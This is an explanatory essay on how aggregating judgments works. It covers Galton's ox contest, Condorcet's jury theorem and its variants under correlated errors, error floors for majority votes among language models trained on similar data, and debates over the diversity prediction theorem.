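# Correlated errors and the limits of crowd wisdom when much information comes from AI

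## Why combining many judgments can beat one

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that a group's combined judgment can come closer to the truth than its members' own judgments do. Aggregation is any rule that turns many judgments into one, such as a majority vote, a mean or a median. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, separates a modest version of the idea, in which the crowd beats its average member, from a bolder one, in which it beats even its best members. Neither version holds for every crowd, because the gain comes from errors that offset one another, and shared errors don't. That condition has been part of voting theory since the eighteenth century. It is now a practical worry because people, websites and other software take so many of their answers from AI systems that resemble one another.

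### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards on which they had written their guesses and discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, leaving 787. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the actual weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent.

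Both of those printed figures are mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, which was 11 pounds too high. Galton reported the mean guess only in a follow-up letter, *Ballot Box* (1907), as 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight.

Individual entrants did much worse. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 pounds or less and another quarter guessed 1,236 or more, so about half missed by at least 35 pounds. One in twenty guessed more than 120 pounds too low. Only one person guessed the right weight, and nobody could have identified that person beforehand.

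The arithmetic behind the good result is short. Write each guess as the true weight $\theta$ plus that person's error $e_i$. The mean of $n$ guesses is then

$$\bar{x} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i ,$$

so the crowd's error is the average of the individual errors, with their signs kept. Take the two people who stood a quarter of the way from each end of Galton's ranking. One was 35 pounds low and the other 39 pounds high, and the average of their two guesses is only 2 pounds off. Something similar happened across the whole pile of cards. By Wallis's ranking 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high, but the low guesses missed by more, and the pounds on the two sides balanced.

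An exact match took some luck. The guesses had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the mean) of about 62 pounds. Theory predicts that the mean of 787 independent guesses with that much scatter and no shared bias will typically miss the true weight by about 2 pounds.

The entrants may not have guessed independently. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader from Cornwall, objected that most people who enter such contests are butchers and farmers, who train for years and compare notes afterwards, so Galton had measured the voice of experts and not the voice of the people. Galton answered that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted having no facts with which to test this. Neither of them discussed how comparing notes can make people better judges while giving them the same habits of error. Galton came close elsewhere, suggesting that the guesses had a lopsided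 distribution partly because the entrants might have relied on a small number of methods or formulas. If many people use the same formula, and it overestimates the weight of a certain build of ox, their guesses will all be too high together. A single contest with a single ox cannot show how much this happened.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Galton's contest asked for a number. The theory for questions with two possible answers, one of them right, is more than a century older. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, published it in 1785 in an essay on majority decisions. The modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) has two premises.

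Condorcet's theorem makes two assumptions about voters. The first is independence, which means that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether any other voter is right. The second is competence, which means that each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority vote among an odd number of voters is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1 as the group becomes very large.

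Take nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever five or more of them are, and the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,9-k} \approx 0.901 .$$

Here $\binom{9}{k}$ counts the ways of choosing which $k$ of the nine voters are right. So nine people who are each wrong nearly a third of the time make a group that is wrong about a tenth of the time. A group of three such voters would be right 78% of the time, and a group of twenty-five would be right 98% of the time.

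Adding two voters to a group of three shows why extra voters help. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. The first three split two to one for the right answer 44.1% of the time, and the newcomers then overturn that result with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, which lowers the group's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The first three split two to one for the wrong answer 18.9% of the time, and the newcomers then overturn that result with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which raises accuracy by about 9 points. The net gain is about 5 points, which brings the group's accuracy to 84%. For the same reason, adding a pair of voters helps at every group size, provided that $p$ is above one half.

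The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of independent votes grows, the share that are correct gets closer to 70%. Since 70% is more than half, the probability of a wrong majority approaches zero.

The result depends on both premises. If competence drops to 40%, nine independent voters produce a correct majority only 27% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone. If eight of the nine copy the ninth, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as the ninth voter alone. The next section covers theorems for the cases between independence and complete copying. The theorem also requires that the question have a right answer. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of central bankers who all want long-run growth but disagree about whether raising interest rates will bring it. The theorem applies to their disagreement, but not to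 one between people who want different things.

Independence is the easier of the two premises to assume wrongly. Voters who never talk to each other can still fail to be independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a tempting mistake to think otherwise. If twelve jurors sit in separate rooms but have all heard the same convincing liar, most of them will go wrong together without influencing one another. The liar is a common cause, something that acts on several sources at once and so correlates their errors. Condorcet's famous theorem leaves out the influence that members of an assembly can have on each other's votes, but another part of his work considers it, according to Urken in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*.

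Independent voters can still agree often. Two independent voters who are each right 70% of the time will both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. If two voters with the same accuracy are both wrong on 20% of questions, rather than the 9% expected under independence, their errors are correlated. One can measure this gap only on questions whose answers are known.

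### Random error, shared bias and error correlation

A version of the theorem applies to estimates of a quantity. If the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average, their mean converges on the true value. Being correct on average plays the role that competence plays in the voting case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition both essential and suspicious. Its failure can easily be mistaken for a failure of independence. In an invented example, four judges estimate the weight of one ox at a spring show and another at an autumn show. The numbers are their errors in pounds.

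| What is wrong with the estimates | Errors in spring | Crowd's error | Errors in autumn | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | −60, −10, +20, +50 | 0 | +40, −50, −20, +30 | 0 |
| Random error plus a shared bias | −20, +30, +60, +90 | +40 | +80, −10, +20, +70 | +40 |
| Random error plus a common cause that varies | −20, +30, +60, +90 | +40 | 0, −90, −60, −10 | −40 |

Random error is the part of the error that differs from judge to judge without any pattern. It cancels exactly in this example because the numbers were made up that way. With real judges it would cancel roughly, and more closely with more judges.

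A shared bias is an error in the same direction made by all or most of the sources. If all four judges learned a rule of thumb that overestimates every ox by 40 pounds, averaging their guesses won't remove that error, and neither will adding thousands of judges who learned the same rule. Someone with a record of past results can see that the crowd always guesses 40 pounds too high and subtract 40 from its average.

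Error correlation is the degree to which sources tend to be wrong on the same questions or in the same direction. In the bottom row, the judges have no lasting bias, but before writing anything down they all listen to the same butcher, who was too high in spring and too low in autumn. Over many shows those errors average out to zero, yet the crowd misses by 40 pounds every time. Subtracting a constant would not help, because nobody knows in advance which way the butcher will err. Adding judges would help only if they had not heard the butcher.

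In spring the second and third rows are identical. Given one question and one set of answers, a shared bias and a correlated error look the same, and they come apart only over a run of questions. The spread of the answers gives neither of them away. In each season the four estimates lie exactly as far apart in all three rows, so a person looking at them would see the same healthy-looking disagreement whether the crowd was right or 40 pounds out. For this reason Douven defines the kind of diversity that makes aggregation pay as weakly correlated errors, and keeps it apart from mere spread among the estimates. (Spread has a theorem of its own, the diversity prediction theorem, which belongs with the mathematics of averages.)

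### Where AI systems get their answers

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict and produce text from a vast amount of existing writing, such as public web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Its developers split this writing into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a question. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

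The first stage of training rewards a model for accurately predicting what people wrote. If thousands of web pages repeat the same false date for a battle, the model is rewarded for predicting that date. Later training corrects some of these errors, and large models get many facts right, but models from two companies can pick up the same mistakes if they are trained on much the same web pages.

A model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so asking it the same question twice can produce two different answers. Asking one model the same question fifty times and taking a majority vote averages away this randomness. It does not remove errors the model has learned, because those are present in all fifty answers.

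After training, a model's internal numbers stay fixed until its developers train it again. To handle recent events or documents that were never in the training text, many systems add retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. The answer then depends partly on what the search finds. This can repair errors from training, since a good page may contradict what the model would otherwise have produced. It can also create a new common cause of error, because two models with nothing in common in their training may still give the same wrong answer if the search step gives both of them the same wrong page.

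Researchers often use language models to grade the output of other models. They may apply Condorcet's reasoning by taking a majority vote among graders from different companies, hoping that different models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this and found that the graders' errors were highly correlated. Morante and colleagues argue that correlated errors are to be expected because models that share training data, design or instructions tend to fail on the same questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) takes up this argument in a study of AI trading signals.

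Anyone consulting a panel of AI models can at least see that every source is a model. Shared reliance on AI is harder to see when someone checks a claim by asking two AI assistants, reading three web pages and phoning a colleague. If these six apparent sources all agree, Condorcet's arithmetic makes the claim look close to certain. But the assistants may have learned from the same text, one of them may have written two of the pages, and the colleague may have asked the other assistant that morning. What happens to aggregation when many apparently separate sources draw on the same models?

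## Majority votes when voters share a cause of error

A lying witness whom all the jurors believe is one kind of common cause. Voters usually also share a language, concepts and methods, which shape what they notice in the evidence. They share surroundings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions noise and heat, which have no bearing on the question but affect how well everyone in the room judges it. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gives the example of birdsong, which might make a whole jury hopeful about a guilty defendant. A private cause, such as one juror's bad night's sleep, can affect only that juror's vote.

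Common causes usually make voters right or wrong together. If one juror is right, that is a sign that the witnesses were honest and the room was comfortable, and those conditions make the other jurors more likely to be right too.

Even if jurors never speak to each other, the truth itself can be a common cause that makes their votes dependent. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty and that guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, so that each juror is right about 90% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones. Over all trials, a juror is right 75% of the time. If an observer learns that the first juror voted correctly, the probability that the defendant is guilty rises from 50% to 60%, and the probability that the second juror is right rises from 75% to 78%.

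### Holding the common causes fixed

The correlation in that example disappears if one looks at guilty and innocent defendants separately. Each juror is right about 90% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent, whatever the other jurors decide. The conditional jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes this kind of independence. For each possible set of facts, the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and all must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 1 as the group grows, as in Condorcet's theorem. In the example, a very large jury would convict nearly all the guilty and acquit nearly all the innocent, because 90% and 60% are both above half.

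Someone who uses this theorem has to choose which facts to hold fixed, and holding only the truth fixed is rarely enough to make the votes independent. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. Even to an observer who knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit suggests that the sun is shining, and therefore that the other jurors will vote to acquit too. Using causal networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that opinions that don't cause one another are independent when all their common causes are held fixed. Holding only the truth fixed guarantees independence if the opinions have no other common cause.

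To make jurors' votes independent, then, one has to hold constant the weather, the testimony, the fingerprints and everything else that reaches more than one juror. But this undermines the assumption that jurors are competent, because some circumstances mislead almost everyone. A juror may be right about most defendants and still be wrong about nearly all innocent people who look exactly like the murderer on a security camera.

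Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, set out the dilemma according to what one holds fixed:

| What one holds fixed | Votes are independent | Each voter is more often right than wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The right answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The right answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

Dietrich describes a tempting argument for Condorcet's theorem that mistakenly supports the theorem's two assumptions under different conditions. It bases competence on court cases in general, where misleading evidence is the exception, but bases independence on one particular case with all its evidence fixed. An observer also usually can't check competence in the particular case. Suppose the evidence points strongly to guilt, so that nearly every juror will vote to convict. Their competence on this case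 is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not, so the observer can't tell which it is without knowing whether the defendant did it.

### The ceiling on a majority's accuracy

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, avoid the dilemma by keeping the assumption that votes are independent given all the circumstances and weakening the assumption about competence. Their competence-sensitive jury theorem allows voters to do worse than a coin toss in some circumstances. Its new premise, tendency to competence, requires a competence of 0.7 to be at least as probable as a competence of 0.3, 0.55 at least as probable as 0.45, and so on for every pair of values equally far above and below one half. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but unless voters are competent in all circumstances, the majority's accuracy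 approaches a limit below 1 as the group grows. That limit is the probability that competence is above one half plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

The law of large numbers explains this when applied to each set of circumstances separately. The majority of a huge crowd is almost always right in circumstances that give each voter a 70% chance of being right, and almost always wrong in circumstances that give each a 30% chance. If the chance is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time. If circumstances are favourable on 70% of questions, neutral on 10% and misleading on 20%, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches 75% as the crowd grows. This limit is the same whether favourable circumstances give each voter a 51% or a 99% chance of being right.

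The tendency to competence affects how a group's accuracy approaches its limit as the group grows. Adding two voters to a group of three raises its accuracy by about 5 percentage points when everyone's competence is 0.7, and lowers it by the same amount when everyone's competence is 0.3. Adding voters therefore helps on balance as long as misleading circumstances are no more common than equally strong favourable ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the idea that favourable circumstances predominate by arguing that the opposite would be unstable, because voters who noticed that they were wrong more often than right could reverse all their answers.

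*Independent Opinions?* contains a simple version of the theorem, with only easy questions, on which every voter has competence $p$, and hard ones, on which every voter has competence $1-p$. The limit is then just the share of easy questions. Suppose that $p$ is 0.7 and that 80% of questions are easy. A single voter is right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62 .$$

The table shows, to the nearest percent, how often majorities of different sizes are right. The last column is for comparison, and is for fully independent voters who are each right 62% of the time.

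| Voters | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Independent voters, each right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% | 68% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 77% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% | 89% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 99% |

With three voters, the common cause makes almost no difference. With 101, it accounts for nearly all the remaining error, and adding more voters will not raise the crowd's accuracy above 80%. On hard questions the crowd gets worse as it grows, because a large group reliably picks the answer that the circumstances favour, which on these questions is wrong. The size of the majority can't be used to tell when this has happened, because a huge crowd splits about 70 to 30 on both kinds of question, in favour of the right answer on easy ones and the wrong answer on hard ones.

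The correlation behind this ceiling is small. Two voters are both right on 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 41%, of questions, while independent voters would both be right on 0.62 × 0.62, or about 38%. The usual correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones, comes to

$$\frac{0.41 - 0.62^2}{0.62 \times 0.38} \approx 0.11 .$$

The steady improvement in the table depends on 0.7 and 0.3 being equally far from one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that when the distances differ, a larger crowd can do worse even if most questions are easy. If the 80–20 split stays the same but voters are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, one voter is right 84% of the time overall and three voters 86%. Accuracy then falls to 85% with nine voters, 83% with twenty-five, and 80% with a huge crowd. A few voters are enough to get nearly all the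 easy questions right, and adding more mainly makes the group more likely to get the hard ones wrong. Modelling by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, described by the Santa Fe Institute, similarly found that small groups were more accurate than larger ones when they faced mostly easy tasks and some harder ones, as a real panel of experts might.

### Opinion leaders and average correlation

Theorists had studied dependent votes well before this. In a model that Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published in 1989, the voters start out independent, each with competence $p$. Then one of them becomes an opinion leader, and each of the others copies the leader's vote with probability $f$. When the leader is wrong, only people who don't copy can be right, so the share of correct votes in a huge crowd is $(1-f)p$. The crowd can overrule the leader's mistakes only if this share is above one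 half, which means

$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p} .$$

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the same threshold in their handbook chapter. For voters with competence 0.7, it is about 29%. If 28% of people copy the leader, a large enough crowd is almost always right. If 30% copy, the crowd is right only when the leader is, so even thousands of voters are right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

In a 1992 article on free speech and correlated votes, Krishna Ladha took a more general approach, using only the average correlation between pairs of votes and making no assumption about who influences whom. If that average is below a certain bound, the majority is more likely to be right than the average voter.

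For a huge crowd of equally competent voters, one can derive the bound from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. According to this inequality, a quantity with mean $p$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of its standard deviation) is at or below one half with probability at most $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + (p-\tfrac12)^2)$. The quantity here is the share of the crowd that votes correctly. If the correlation between any two votes is $r$, the variance of this share is close to $r\,p(1-p)$. The majority beats a single voter if its probability of error is below $1-p$, and the inequality guarantees this whenever

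$$r < \left(1 - \frac{1}{2p}\right)^2 .$$

For voters with competence 0.7, the bound is about 0.08. It is the square of the opinion-leader threshold because, when people copy a leader with probability $f$, the correlation between two of their votes is $f^2$. The crowd therefore stops correcting its leader exactly where Ladha's guarantee ends, so nobody can relax the bound without knowing more about how the votes depend on one another.

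A crowd whose correlation exceeds the bound can still be much more accurate than a single voter. For voters who are right 62% of the time, the bound is about 0.04. The crowd in the table above has a correlation of 0.11, nearly three times the bound, yet its majority is right 80% of the time.

Ladha returned to the problem in 1993, this time assuming an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes one voter from another. Dietrich reports that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than an individual. Except in extreme cases, however, the observer never becomes certain that the majority is right, no matter how many people vote.

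### Jurors who all see the same evidence

In the opinion-leader model, mild dependence slows a crowd's approach to certainty but doesn't prevent it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this misses something about real juries. Jurors in an actual trial all see the same body of evidence, which doesn't grow with the jury. A larger jury would know more if each new juror instead inspected the crime scene from a new angle and found a separate clue.

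In Dietrich and List's model, the facts of the crime influence the votes only through the evidence. A juror's competence is the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, meaning someone who draws the best possible conclusion from it without knowing the truth. They assume that this probability is always above one half. But the ideal reading can still be false. If the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and that person has no alibi, an ideal observer may well conclude that the person is guilty.

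The majority verdict can therefore be wrong for two reasons. Jurors may misread the evidence, which a majority vote corrects more reliably as the jury grows, or the evidence itself may be misleading, which no number of jurors can correct. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. This upper limit applies even if every juror is excellent at weighing evidence and, unlike the opinion-leader threshold, it applies however rarely the common cause misleads.

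The model also limits what a unanimous verdict can prove. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, that the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten, and that each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. If twelve jurors all vote guilty, the probability that the defendant is guilty is about 90%. In Condorcet's model, where each juror is independently right 70% of the time, it would be more than 99.99%. Adding jurors cannot raise the probability above 90% when they share the same evidence, so a court that required 95% certainty could not convict on a unanimous vote from a jury of any size.

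A group could get past the ceiling only if its evidence kept growing as voters joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, and chemists who each run a separate experiment on the same liquid, but finds full independence implausible even in these cases. For an ordinary group with a fixed stock of evidence, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a larger role for deliberation and education than the classical theorem allows. Jurors who pool what they know share more evidence, which seems harmful under Condorcet's premises, but they may also meet misleading circumstances less often.

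### An error floor for correlated models

The same reasoning applies to AI models that share training data. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study language models that judge statements to be true or false, and calculate how much error remains when the number of models grows without limit. In place of easy and hard questions they use a factor that varies continuously. For each question, model $j$ has a hidden score

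$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j .$$

Here $U$ is a random number that all the models share, and $\xi_j$ is a random number specific to model $j$. One can think of $U$ as how favourable the question is to models of this kind. Both numbers follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots ensure that each score also follows this distribution and that any two scores have correlation $\rho$.

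A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold $\tau$. The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$, the threshold must be $\tau = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, which is about −0.52 for an accuracy of 0.7.

Now fix the shared factor at some value $u$. The only randomness left is private, so the models' errors are independent, and each model is wrong with probability

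$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

In an unlimited crowd of models this is also the share that is wrong. The majority fails when the share is above one half, which happens when the numerator is positive, or in other words when $u$ is below $\tau/\sqrt{\rho}$. The probability that the shared factor is that low is the error floor:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

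For models with accuracy 0.7, the floor is about 5% when $\rho$ is 0.1 and about 20% when $\rho$ is 0.4. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it rises to 30%, the error rate of a single model. Turkmen and colleagues also show that, under the theorem's assumptions, a majority vote is the best possible way to combine these models' answers when true and false statements are equally common, so no other method would get below the floor.

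Those assumptions include equal accuracy for all models and the same correlation between every pair, and neither holds for real models. To test the bell-curve part of the description, Turkmen and colleagues fitted a more flexible version, with a separate correlation for each pair, to twelve models' answers to medical questions. Errors simulated from this version closely matched how often different numbers of models had failed on the same question. This supports the general form of the statistical model, but not the exact floor for any real panel.

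The $\rho$ in the formula is a latent correlation, meaning the correlation between hidden scores, and it is larger than the correlation one would calculate from a list of right and wrong answers. For models with accuracy 0.7, a latent correlation of 0.4 produces an observed correlation of only about 0.25, and a latent correlation of 0.1 produces one of about 0.06. Someone who measured 0.25 and put it straight into the formula would get a floor of 15% instead of 20%. To avoid this, Turkmen and colleagues measure how often two models fail together and calculate the latent correlation that would produce that rate. Their average latent correlation for the twelve models was 0.55.

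### Equal correlations with different ceilings

Even a correctly measured correlation does not determine how accurate a large crowd can be. In each of these five invented crowds, a voter is right about 62% of the time and the observed correlation between two voters is about 0.11.

| How the votes depend on one another | Accuracy of an unlimited crowd |
|---|---|
| Competence 0.52 on 72% of questions, 0.88 on the rest | 100% |
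| Competence 0.7 on 80% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 80% |
| One shared factor, as in the error-floor theorem | 77% |
| Each voter copies an opinion leader 33% of the time | 62% |
| Competence 0.49 on 60% of questions, 0.82 on the rest | 40% |

The crowds in the top and bottom rows are very similar question by question. On their harder questions, one has competence just above one half and the other just below it, so with enough voters the first crowd's majority is almost always right on these questions and the second's is almost always wrong. Such a crowd would need thousands of voters to get near its limit. The accuracy of a large crowd's majority depends on how often the common cause pushes the typical voter's competence below one half, which pairwise correlation measures only indirectly. Anyone predicting that accuracy should therefore also look at how many voters fail on the same question,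 and in particular how often more than half do.

### Voters of unequal ability

The jury theorems above and the error floor both assume that all voters are equally competent in any given circumstances. Without that assumption, a larger group can do worse even if its members are independent and all better than a coin toss. For example, if two voters who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker voters can outvote the stronger one.

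If each new voter is less likely to be right than the last, and that probability falls towards one half quickly enough, the majority's accuracy can also fall towards one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Condorcet's result that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows still holds if the average competence of independent voters stays above one half. But enlarging the group is no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy each time. Drawing the members of every group at random from the same pool restores that guarantee, because larger groups are then not made up of the best people plus weaker additions.

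## Averages, diversity and the effective number of sources

Weak judges can make an average less accurate, just as weak voters can make a majority less accurate. But an average also depends on the size and direction of each judge's error, so a poor judge who errs in the opposite direction from everyone else can improve it. Much of the debate about how much such differences help concerns one equation, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem.

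### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that $n$ sources estimate a quantity whose true value is $\theta$. Call their estimates $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the mean of those estimates $c$. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2 .$$

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals. The last term is the diversity, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

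To prove the theorem, split each individual error into two parts, $s_i-\theta = (s_i-c) + (c-\theta)$, and square it:

$$(s_i-\theta)^2 = (s_i-c)^2 + 2(s_i-c)(c-\theta) + (c-\theta)^2 .$$

Averaging over all the sources makes the middle term vanish, because distances above and below a mean cancel. The average individual error therefore equals the diversity plus the crowd's error, and moving the diversity to the other side gives the theorem. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) describes it as a version of Pythagoras's theorem. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994.

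Suppose the truth is 49 and three people estimate 48, 47 and 51. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 4, which average 3.00. Their mean is 48.67, and their diversity, the average squared distance of the estimates from that mean, is 2.89. The crowd's squared error is 3.00 − 2.89, or 0.11, and its mean is closer to the truth than any of the three estimates.

If every estimate is raised by 10, to 58, 57 and 61, the estimates are as far apart as before, so the diversity is still 2.89. But the average individual squared error rises to 96.33 and the crowd's squared error to about 93.4. The theorem still holds, so it cannot show that a crowd is accurate. It guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error. The people who guessed 57 and 58 both did better than the mean.

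Page's slides for a talk, *Leveraging Diversity*, apply the theorem to Galton's ox. The average squared error is 2,956.0 and the diversity is 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error is 0.6, which means its estimate was off by less than a pound. (The standard deviation of 62 pounds given earlier implies a diversity closer to 3,800, but the average squared error and the diversity still nearly cancel.) They nearly cancel because the visitors' high and low misses balanced, which need not happen with another crowd or another question.

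### Whether diversity matters as much as ability

Page bases his argument for diversity on the equation, which gives individual error and diversity equal weight. An organiser who picks the most accurate people without regard to how they differ considers only one of the two. If the three best forecasters all think alike, their average is no better than any one of their forecasts.

The slides support this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006 and offered $1 million for predicting users' film ratings 10% better than Netflix's own system. One team, BellKor, started with 107 models. The best improved on Netflix's system by 6.8%, and a combination improved on it by 8.4%. After BellKor merged with other teams, its best single model reached 8.4% and its combination 10.1%, which was enough to win. The contest scored entries by squared error, so the theorem applies directly, but it guarantees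 only that a combination beats its average member. These combinations also beat their best members, an empirical result that supports Page more strongly than the equation does.

*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulates individuals who each look at a few attributes of a situation and predict a good or bad outcome. A majority vote decides the group's prediction. In some runs a correct prediction always paid the same, and in others it paid more when fewer people were right, as in a betting market. The market payments, combined with a ban on copying successful predictors, produced the most accurate groups and the least accurate individuals. Letting individuals copy one another made the groups less accurate. Rewarding unusual correct predictions led individuals to study attributes that others neglected.

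Diversity and ability are still not interchangeable, because the two terms in the equation depend on the same estimates, so changing one estimate usually changes both terms. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins the group that guessed 48, 47 and 51.

| Fourth estimate | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
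| 51 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 0.06 |
| 52 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 32.50 | 26.25 | 6.25 |

A newcomer who guesses 51 raises diversity slightly more than they raise individual error, so the crowd's estimate improves. One who guesses 52 or 60 also raises diversity but raises individual error more, so the estimate gets worse. The best newcomer in the table, who guesses 50, makes the group less diverse.

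Romaniega gives an example with two estimates in which diversity more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, while the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. He also points out an asymmetry that is hard to see in the equation. Reducing the average individual error far enough must eventually reduce the crowd's error, because the crowd's error can never exceed it. Increasing diversity doesn't guarantee a smaller crowd error, and it eventually forces the average individual error up, because that error can never be smaller than the diversity.

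Page sometimes overlooks this. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page says that a large collective error requires low diversity, and so blames the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. Yet if the truth is 49 and three people guess 39, 59 and 79, their guesses are about ninety times as diverse as the original three, and their mean is still off by 10. Page is more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

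Diversity helps when the average individual error stays the same, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes, but in practice that error often changes too. Wood and colleagues trained groups of small neural networks and groups of larger ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks' predictions differed more from one another, but the larger networks were individually so much better that their combined predictions were more accurate. In a comparison of two ways to combine decision trees, the more diverse method eventually did better. Random forests, which deliberately make their trees differ, started out behind a simpler method called bagging but overtook it as the number of trees grew.

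Page also cites a separate result, published with Lu Hong in 2004 and often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns problem-solving in which people take turns improving a solution, with no averaging. In a simulation described in the slides, 20 randomly chosen problem-solvers almost always beat the 20 best.

The accompanying theorem assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that there is always somebody who can improve an imperfect solution, and that even the best person sometimes gets stuck. It compares a large random group with copies of the best person, who by assumption achieve no more together than one of them alone. Romaniega argues that these assumptions already contain the conclusion, since a large enough random group will include everyone needed to reach a perfect solution, and normally the best person too. Romaniega also proves that the abler group does better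 under different assumptions, which allow one member of the diverse group to make one solution worse and let disagreement end the search. That theorem depends just as heavily on its assumptions, so neither settles which group would do better in practice.

### Other ways of measuring error

In *The Error of Crowds* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to using the equation as a reason to defer to average opinion, because it holds for any set of numbers. If the weights of a panel of experts, in pounds, were treated as estimates of the price of oil, the mean weight would still have a smaller squared error than the individual weights have on average. In the comments, he adds that it is surprising how nearly people's errors cancel when they guess the number of beans in a jar, and that no inequality about averages can explain this.

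The essay's other objection is that the benefit of averaging depends on squaring the errors. Suppose a teacher deducts the square root of each student's miss, and all the students miss in the same direction. The students will lose fewer marks on average than their mean estimate would. For the estimates 58, 57 and 61, the misses of 9, 8 and 12 have square roots that average 3.098, while the mean's miss of 9.67 has a square root of 3.109. Penalties that level off like this are common. For example, a rescue party will find nothing whether it searches ten miles from a crash site or twenty.

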